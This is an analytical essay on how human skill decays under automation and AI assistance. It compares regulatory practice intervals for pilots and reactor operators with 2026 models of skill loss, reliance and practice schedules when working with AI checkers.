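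The rules don't explain why these numbers were chosen. Their source notes, which go back to May 1978 for the airline rule and March 1987 for the reactor shifts, list only amendments, so any explanation would have to come from the notices that accompanied the rules or from older versions. The airline figure has been stable, since the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* (2008) also requires three takeoffs and landings in 90 days.

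Neither rule changed in 2025 or the first half of 2026. The airline pilot rule was last amended in June 2024 and the reactor operator rule in December 2024. The reactor rules may change soon. Hale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, reports that in September the NRC proposed a broad revision of its regulations, including more flexibility in licensing control-room staff. Hale's summary doesn't mention the shift minimum. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists March 31, 2027, as the expected date for the final version of what appears to be the same rule.

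### What a 90-day rule assumes

A fixed interval implies something about the danger, even if nobody calculated it. The exact condition for the cheapest schedule can be solved for λH instead of for T:

λH/c = δ/(1 − e^(−δT)(1 + δT))

With δ at 0.5 and T at 90 days, the result is about 71, so a 90-day interval minimizes expected cost only if the yearly harm that full skill would prevent is about 71 times the cost of a session. With the plant's $2,000 sessions, λH would have to be $143,000 a year, about 40 percent more than it is.

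The ratio is higher when forgetting is slower, because the stakes must then be higher to justify frequent practice. It is 127 at a δ of 0.27, the best estimate for the microsurgery students' speed, and 32 at a δ of 1.28, the figure from Tatel's accuracy results.

A fixed interval guarantees different minimum skill levels for skills that fade at different rates. A 90-day limit keeps skill above 88 percent if the decay rate δ is 0.5. The same limit would guarantee 94 percent at a δ of 0.27, but only 73 percent at 1.28.

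The calculation can't be used to estimate λH for many airline pilots, because they land often enough in their ordinary work that the rule requires no extra sessions. Relief pilots on long international flights, who share the flying with a larger crew, are a better comparison. *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*, in Flying, describes restoring landing currency in the simulator as a routine chore for them. Many domestic pilots also had to do this during the pandemic.

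Suppose a relief pilot's session costs $2,000 and an emergency forces that pilot to land the plane once in 1,000 years of service. The 90-day interval would then be cheapest if H were $143 million. If a crash cost $1 billion, H would be that large if a pilot with no retained landing skill were 14 percentage points more likely to crash than one fresh from practice. These figures are invented but not absurd, so the 90-day rule could be about right for relief pilots even if nobody derived it this way.

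The same kind of comparison works for the two reactor cycles. At a δ of 0.5, yearly practice is cheapest when λH is 5.5 times the session cost, and practice every two years is cheapest when it is 1.9 times. If every item cost the same to practice and skill at each faded equally fast, the yearly items should be about three times as important as the others. Loss of coolant may well be that much more important than a failed instrument. It is less obvious that an ordinary shutdown is three times as important as a main steam line break, though a shutdown happens far more often.

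### The US Navy's argument for quarterly training

The Naval Safety Center's *The Half-Life of "Scared"* uses accident records to estimate how often sailors need safety training. The Center's analysts studied 15 years of mishaps and simulated how long after an earlier mishap a seamanship mishap would follow. The mean was 193 days. About 68 percent of the simulated mishaps came between 154 and 232 days after the previous one, and only 0.4 percent came within 90 days of a mishap in the most serious class. The Center concluded that sailors stay frightened, and therefore careful, for about 90 days and are complacent after six months. It recommended safety training every quarter, including a review of past mishaps.

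An average gap of 193 days between mishaps is not evidence that vigilance fades, because mishaps that happened at random would also have an average gap. But if they were random, 37 percent would happen within 90 days of the previous one, so the argument for fading vigilance depends on the 0.4 percent figure.

That figure is almost exactly what a bell curve with a mean of 193 days and a standard deviation of 39 days would give, but that spread is surprisingly narrow for gaps between individual accidents. At one mishap every 193 days, 15 years would contain about 28 gaps, and the *average* of 28 random gaps would have a standard deviation of about 36 days. The analysts may therefore have simulated the average gap and mistaken its spread for the spread of single gaps. If so, the quiet 90 days after a mishap are an artifact of the calculation. The two-page lesson mentions exponential distributions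 and z-scores, which would fit this explanation, but it doesn't describe the simulation in enough detail to show whether this happened.

The term "half-life" is also misleading. If vigilance halved every 193 days, it would have fallen to 72 percent after 90 days, which is hard to reconcile with a period of almost no mishaps. Even if the figures were sound, they would describe how fear fades after an accident, not how skill fades after practice. A talk about old accidents may do much less to keep a crew alert than a recent accident of its own.

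Quarterly training may still be sensible, since the plant's best interval is not much longer than a quarter. But that interval depends on the plant's costs and decay rate, and the Navy analysis measured neither costs nor decay.

### Whether counting practice secures skill

A rule that counts practice can leave long gaps. A pilot may make all three landings in one simulator session and none for the next 90 days, and gets no extra credit for spreading them out. If one landing restored skill as well as three do, spacing the landings 30 days apart would cut the average skill loss from 5.9 percent to 2.0 percent at the plant's decay rate, before counting any benefit from the spacing effect.

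Calendar quarters allow even longer gaps. A reactor operator could work five 12-hour shifts at the start of January and the next five at the end of June, and keep active status despite a gap of about 172 days. A skill with a δ of 0.5 would fall to 79 percent in that time. The requalification program probably fills much of the gap. At Southern Nuclear, for example, operators train about every five or six weeks.

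A pilot can also meet a required count without practicing the skill that matters. Three takeoffs and landings may involve only a few minutes of flying by hand, and they needn't include recovering from an upset or taking over suddenly from the autopilot. The eCFR's *§ 135.247 Pilot qualifications*, which covers commuter and charter flights, counts only takeoffs and landings in which the pilot alone handled the controls, but the airline rule has no such wording.

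The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has recognized that landings alone may not be enough. In January 2013 it issued a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, because data showed an increase in manual handling errors. The FAA warned that constant use of automation could weaken a pilot's ability to recover the aircraft quickly, and that larger crews on long flights could leave some pilots with little chance to practice. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low and to emphasize manual flying in training. The alert was advisory and set no minimum number of hours or flights.

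Three years later, the transportation department's auditor examined the FAA's oversight in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2016). According to Gan and Gan, the auditor found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots trained to use automation also stayed proficient at manual flight, and was not well placed to determine how often they flew manually. AINonline's *FAA's Oversight of Pilot Automation Training Questioned* (2016) reports that the FAA also had no process for assessing whether pilots monitored the automation adequately.

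The FAA estimated that pilots across the industry use automation for 90 percent of flight time, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General. At that rate, a pilot who flew 800 hours a year would be aboard for about 80 hours of flying without automation. The crew would share those hours, and an individual pilot might get almost none of them. The FAA therefore can't use an industry average to identify which pilots are out of practice.

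The FAA encouraged more practice but had no way to find out whether it was happening. A record of each pilot's manual flying would have helped. Recent flying predicted manual performance in the simulator studies of airline pilots, so counting it has some value, even though an hour in calm weather probably teaches less than an hour of handling failures.

Gan and Gan suggest that organizations with automated checkers copy the structure of the reactor rules. People would do a minimum amount of checking without the automation, take regular unaided tests, and work under supervision after falling below the minimum. Organizations would base the minimum on how many errors people need to catch, not on a number of hours.

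A test needs many cases to measure skill precisely. In Gan and Gan's example, a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases can show that a team has only about a third of the detection ability it needs, but not how much skill the team loses in one period. The chemical plant could never simulate that many failures for one operator. If it ran ten and required nine successes, an operator who handles 90 percent of failures would fail the test 26 percent of the time, and one who handles only 80 percent would pass 38 percent of the time. A test this short is more useful for deciding who should practice again soon than for proving that anyone meets the minimum standard.

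## Practice under AI that keeps improving

In 2026 several groups of researchers published models of how people keep or lose skills while they work with AI. In these models, people do some share of the ordinary work themselves, and their skill grows or fades depending on how large that share is. None of the models includes an interval between practice sessions.

A practice schedule can be compared with such a share by dividing the length of a session by the interval between sessions, both in working days. Half a day every 60 working days, or once a quarter in a year of 240 working days, is 0.83 percent of the work. The chemical plant's best interval of 108 days contains about 71 working days, so half-day sessions would take up 0.7 percent of the operator's time.

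Converting the practice schedule to a share of working time discards the timing, so a model that contains only the share can't distinguish one half-day at the controls per quarter from ten days in a row every five years. Both come to 0.83 percent, as does four minutes a day. If skill decays at the plant's rate and each session restores it fully, average skill is 94 percent with the quarterly half-day and 37 percent with the ten days every five years.

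### Why a better checker can leave people less prepared

Gan and Gan model an organization whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. Their reserve calculation took the required level of skill as given. In their main model, the organization chooses how much skill to keep. Staff lose 15 percent of their detection skill K in each period and then add new skill:

next period's K = 0.85K + skill gained from practice and training

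Practice means having people do some of the routine checking, which is slower than leaving it to the AI. Training takes place outside routine work. A little training is cheap, but each additional amount costs more than the last, so the organization trains people first and adds practice only if it wants more skill than cheap training provides.

In the long run, the checker is down for 20 percent of periods. Outages last about eight periods on average, and working spells last about 33.

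How many errors people catch depends on the total evidence they have: 0.25 for what untrained people can see, plus their skill K, plus the checker's contribution G, which drops to zero in an outage. If they wrongly flag 5 percent of sound work, the share of errors they catch is

Φ(√(0.25 + K + G) − 1.645)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below the point z standard deviations above its mean. Gan and Gan compared three checkers, with a G of 2.25, 6.25 and 16, and computed the cheapest policy for an organization that bears all the harm from missed errors:

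| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Skill K | Errors caught while the checker works | Errors caught when an outage begins | Errors caught after 10 periods of outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the organization catches almost every error in normal operation but only about a fifth when an outage begins. The outage figures are for an outage that follows a long stretch without one, which is the worst case. Rebuilding starts at once, so most of the difference between the three organizations disappears within ten periods.

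The organization in this example foresees the loss of skill and accepts it, because skill adds little to a good checker. If K is 0.48, one more unit of skill raises the share of errors caught by 10 percentage points with the weakest checker but by only 0.2 points with the best. The same unit would add 16 points during an outage, but outages take up only a fifth of the time.

This result holds only if people contribute something while the checker works. If their skill mattered only during outages, a better checker would not by itself make it less valuable. The chemical plant's operator, for example, adds nothing between failures, so a control system that held temperatures more steadily would leave the best practice interval at 108 days, unless it also changed how often failures happened or how much harm they did.

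Evidence must also have diminishing returns, meaning that an extra unit of skill adds less when the checker contributes more. Gan and Gan prove that this always holds in their model if people are allowed to wrongly flag more than 2.28 percent of sound work. Under a stricter limit, it can fail when people catch few errors. A reviewer who needs strong evidence before raising an alarm gains little from the first weak clue, so a second clue may add more than the first. At a 1 percent limit, returns increase where people catch between about 4 and 28 percent of errors, and a better checker could then make skill more valuable. This can't happen with a working checker that catches at least half of the errors without skilled help.

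On average, the organization is still better off with the best checker. Over long simulations, it misses 8.8 percent of errors with the best checker and 15.0 percent with the weakest, even though it misses more during outages with the best checker (41.3 percent against 23.0). These averages assume that errors are no more common during outages than at other times.

### Long outages and the price of a floor

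In the plant's cost model, a failure is a single event, so the operator cannot train during it. In Gan and Gan's model, an outage can last long enough for new training to help, which changes when it is worthwhile to build skill.

They compared two patterns of outage with the middle checker, each with the checker down for 20 percent of periods. In one, the chance of an outage did not depend on whether the checker had been down the period before, so outages lasted 1.25 periods on average. In the other, they lasted about eight. With short outages, the first unit of skill was worth 2.46 whether or not the checker was working. With long ones, it was worth 1.98 while the checker worked and 4.38 during an outage. Long outages therefore weaken the case for building that skill in advance but strengthen the case for building it once an outage has started. To plan practice, an organization needs to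 know how long outages usually last, as well as a vendor's promise that the service will be up 80 percent of the time.

Gan and Gan also calculated the cost of a skill floor, which requires the organization to always have enough skill to catch at least 50 percent of errors if the checker goes down. The floor adds no cost with the two weaker checkers, because the lowest-cost policy already meets it. With the best checker, it raises the cost per period from 0.701 to 0.807, or about 15 percent.

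That is still a third less than the 1.203 with the middle checker, so an organization that wants to maintain the floor should buy the best checker anyway and use part of the saving to maintain skill. To stay at the floor through a long working spell, it would have to keep about 31 percent of routine work for people, in addition to training. That is about a day and a half per week, far more than the plant operator's 0.7 percent.

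Gan and Gan describe their parameters as illustrative, not estimated, and do not specify the length of a period. If a period is three months, losing 15 percent per period corresponds to a decay rate δ of 0.65 per year, close to the rate Tatel's results imply for speed. If a period is one month, δ is 1.95. The costs of practice, training and missed errors are also illustrative, so neither the 21.5 percent nor the 15 percent is a forecast for any real organization.

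A proposed experiment would test the mechanism. Teams would receive a checker in random order, and researchers would periodically test them without it. Some teams, chosen at random, would also receive extra training. If their unaided performance held up while the other teams' fell, lost practice would be the likely cause of the decline.

### Capability and reliability

Singh and colleagues separately model improvements in AI's capability, meaning how good its work is, and its reliability, meaning how rarely it fails. In their simplest case, a single firm employs a worker who is less productive than the AI. The firm involves the worker only so that the worker builds skill for the next period, when the worker has to do the job alone if the AI fails.

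Workers in this model learn both from a functioning AI and from practicing when it fails, so they need some of each. If the AI fails with probability π, a fully involved worker each period closes a fraction φπ(1 − π) of the gap between their skill and the AI's capability. For a worker who is not involved at all, the gap widens by a fraction γ(1 − π). The table uses φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3, from one of Singh and colleagues' examples.

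| Chance that the AI fails | Gap closed with full involvement | Gap added with no involvement | Involvement that keeps skill steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5% | 3% | 40% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 15% | 55% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 27% | 86% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 30% | 98% |

Workers learn fastest when the AI fails half the time, but the firm does not involve them most at that point. It involves them less and less as the AI's future reliability rises, because it expects to need them less often. Involvement can peak at intermediate reliability only if workers can change employers, because firms then also use the chance to learn as a way to attract them.

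The AI's future capability doesn't affect the single firm's choice, because the worker's skill matters only when the AI fails. Gan and Gan's result differs because their reviewers also contribute while the checker works. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) identifies another way capability can matter. If the AI's output improves but it fails as often as before, people may put in less effort, and overall productivity can fall.

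The last column of the table quantifies Bainbridge's irony. The more reliable the AI is, the more of the work a person must stay involved in to keep the same skill. But workers in this model never practice on simulated failures. A plant with a good simulator can simulate a failure every quarter even if the real system never fails, so the 98 percent figure would not apply to it.

The model's pattern of skill loss is also unusual. Workers furthest below the AI lose the most skill and those who match it lose none, whereas under exponential forgetting the most skilled people lose the most. The 1970 balancing experiment offers some support for Singh and colleagues' model, because the weaker students got worse over two weeks while the better ones improved. But two weeks is a short time, and nobody in the experiment worked with automation.

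The firm's choice can be very sensitive to future reliability. In the same example, where the AI's capability is 0.5, the firm wants the worker to have a skill of 0.25 in the next period if the chance of failure will then be 35 percent. If the chance will be 30 percent, the target drops to 0.08, which is so low that the firm involves none of the workers the model covers. The drop is steep because the value of skill and the wage paid for it both rise almost in a straight line as skill increases, so a small change in either can move the target a long way. Under the plant's square-root rule, the same fall in the failure rate would lengthen the practice interval by only 8 percent.

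Steady improvement would still end practice at the plant within a few years. Suppose the rate starts at one failure every ten years and halves every year, while the harm from an unskilled response stays the same. An owner who recalculated the interval between sessions each year would lengthen it from 108 days to 157, then 229, then 340. After about six and a half years, practice would no longer be worth its cost. An owner who expected the improvement would stop after five and a half years at the latest, because some of the protection from each session would come later, when failures are rarer.

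### How much skill a little practice keeps

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, use a simple law for how skill changes:

dS/dt = κ[S̄(1 − u) − S]

Here S is the worker's skill, S̄ is the worker's maximum skill, u is the share of work given to AI, and κ sets how fast skill changes. Skill settles at S̄(1 − u), so a worker who gives half the work to AI ends up with half their maximum skill.

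By this result, someone who practices for half a day every 60 working days and leaves everything else to AI would end up with 0.83 percent of full skill. The model used for the chemical plant gives an average of 94 percent for the same schedule.

The two models agree about forgetting. If u is 1, the law becomes dS/dt = −κS, which is the exponential forgetting curve with κ in place of δ. Caosun and Aral mostly set κ at 0.3 per year, so their workers forget more slowly than the plant's operator, whose δ is 0.5. The disagreement is about recovery, as the same law written in two parts shows:

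dS/dt = κ(1 − u)(S̄ − S) − κuS

The first part is learning during unaided work, and the second is forgetting during work with AI. Because κ is the same in both, a worker at half of full skill gains as much in an hour of unaided work as they lose in an hour of work with AI. Even a worker who gave up AI completely would need 2.3 years to regain half of the lost skill, while the plant's operator regains all of it in one session.

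Caosun and Aral recommend regular unaided practice and compare it to pilots flying by hand. In their model, this practice raises κ, which gives managers a reason to rely less on AI. But if u stays the same, a higher κ speeds up learning and forgetting equally, and the worker ends up with the same skill as with a lower κ.

A footnote in their paper allows the two speeds to differ. If practice restores skill r times as fast as disuse removes it, the share of full skill that a worker keeps is

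(1 − u)/((1 − u) + u/r)

| Speed of practice relative to disuse (r) | Half the work unaided | 10% unaided | 0.83% unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 91% | 53% | 8% |
| 100 | 99% | 92% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 89% |

Keeping 94 percent with one half-day of practice per quarter requires an r of about 1,900, which means practice must work about 1,900 times as fast as disuse.

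That is possible for a narrow manual skill. A year after their course, the microsurgery students made 13 more errors than before, and half an hour of stitching cut the increase to five. Assuming exponential loss and a working year of 1,920 hours, r would be roughly 9,000. Some of the recovery may only have been warming up, and a five-minute rest is too short to tell whether the recovery lasted. But even if r were ten times smaller, practicing for half a day each quarter would keep nearly 90 percent of the skill.

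Broad professional judgment could be much harder to restore. Caosun and Aral apply their model to work such as financial analysis, and in one example they lower κ to 0.1 to represent expertise that takes about ten years to build. An analyst probably could not restore ten years of varied experience in an afternoon.

Relearning is also unlikely to be as slow as learning for the first time. Under Caosun and Aral's law, a beginner and a lapsed expert who both have 40 percent of full skill improve at the same speed. Studies of relearning, such as the 1971 study of commercial pilots, suggest that the expert would improve faster.

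The plant operator probably needs both kinds of skill. A single session may be enough to relearn how to steady the pressure with a familiar valve, as the plant's cost model assumes. But working out why three instruments disagree may depend on having seen many strange faults, more than an operator can see in a few hours of simulator time each year.

### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers would need to measure how fast people lose a skill when they stop using it and how fast they regain it per hour of practice. The colonoscopy study can't provide the rate of recovery, because it didn't measure how doctors regained their skill. Caosun and Aral suggest randomly varying the amount of AI use within a firm and testing people without AI at the start and every six months.

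Such a trial should include a group that does no unaided work and a group that does very little. The table shows what each group would retain after two years if everyone started with full skill and lost it through disuse at a rate of 0.3 per year.

| Unaided work | If practice is as fast as disuse | If practice is 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 55% |
| 10% | 59% | 92% |
| 50% | 77% | 99% |

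The two possibilities differ most in the 10 percent group, by 33 percentage points. But if practice has a strong effect, the tests every six months would themselves restore skill, especially in the group that otherwise gets no practice. Researchers should therefore test different people on each date.

The trial could also test whether timing matters. Some people could do their 10 percent as about 48 minutes each day, and others as nearly five weeks in a row each year. If the two groups' average skill remained different, a model would have to include the interval between practice periods as well as the share of time spent practicing.

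*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) describes a cheaper method that uses a firm's own records. The firm would log which tasks people gave to AI, occasionally ask them to do one unaided, and use the results to estimate how fast they gain and lose skill. But if people chose when to use AI, the estimates could confuse the effect of practice with other differences between people who chose to practice more and those who chose to practice less.

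### When reliance and skill loss feed each other

In Caosun and Aral's model, whoever chooses u knows how it will affect skill. Heavy use of AI can still be rational, because the gains come early and the losses come late. In one example, a manager who expects to stay for three years gives 26 percent of the work to AI, while a worker planning a ten-year career would give it 14 percent. The worker ends up with 75 percent of full skill under the manager's choice, compared with 86 percent under the worker's own.

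In Huang and Vishnoi's model, people don't plan ahead. They give more work to AI whenever its results look better than their own. They then practice less and lose skill, which makes the AI's results look better still. The reverse can also happen, when people who outperform the AI rely on it less and improve further.

There are two stable outcomes. Some people end up with full skill and give nothing to AI, while others end up with no skill and give it everything. A boundary separates the starting points that lead to each, so two similar people can end up far apart. For someone exactly as skilled as the AI, the boundary lies where the share of work given to AI is

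(1 − a)/(1 − a + Δa)

where a is the AI's skill on a scale from 0 to 1, and Δ is the strength of disuse relative to practice. With Huang and Vishnoi's default values, an a of 0.5 and a Δ of 2, the boundary is one-third. A person who gives the AI less than that goes on to full skill, and one who gives it more loses everything.

Better AI moves the boundary between reaching full skill and losing it. A person with a skill of 0.5 who gives 20 percent of the work to an equally skilled AI is on the way to full skill. If a new version raises the AI's skill to 0.9, even a person who matched it could safely delegate only about 5 percent, and less skilled people no more than that. The person in the example, who still delegates 20 percent, is now on the way to losing the skill. Huang and Vishnoi prove that better AI never makes it safe to delegate more, and that every starting point is exactly on the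 boundary for some level of AI skill.

How worrying this is depends on r, the same unknown ratio as before, because Δ is 1/r. If practice builds skill 1,000 times as fast as disuse erodes it, someone whose skill equals the AI's at 0.9 can give the AI up to 99 percent of the work and still reach full skill.

A fixed practice schedule would break the loop, because practice time would not shrink when the AI's results looked good. Huang and Vishnoi show that skill settles at a single level when the share of work given to AI is fixed. With their default Δ of 2, however, practicing 0.83 percent of the time would keep only about 0.4 percent of full skill.

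Huang and Vishnoi meant the model to describe general patterns and did not fit it to data. In the model, anyone who works without AI eventually becomes perfect and overtakes the AI, so heavy reliance always lowers output in the end. But a plant's control system may hold temperatures more steadily than any operator could. The operator's loss of skill would then do no harm until the system failed, and the model does not include such failures.

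Improving AI may also take away the work people first learn a skill on. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with junior and senior staff and an AI that covers more tasks every year. Juniors can become seniors only by practicing on tasks the AI doesn't cover, and there are fewer of these as its coverage grows. In the main scenario, the firm has too few seniors from 2032. It loses 1.5 percent of its output by 2035 and 9 percent by 2050. The dates are rough because Catrinescu had no measurement of how fast AI takes over work that now depends on experience.

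Catrinescu advises deliberately assigning juniors to tasks that the AI doesn't cover and making them answerable for the results. In the model, juniors can't learn by hand on tasks that the AI already covers, which may be too pessimistic. Reactor operators learn much of their job on simulators before they run a real plant, and a firm could have its juniors do some covered work without AI until they were competent. They would need to acquire the skill before refresher sessions could maintain it.
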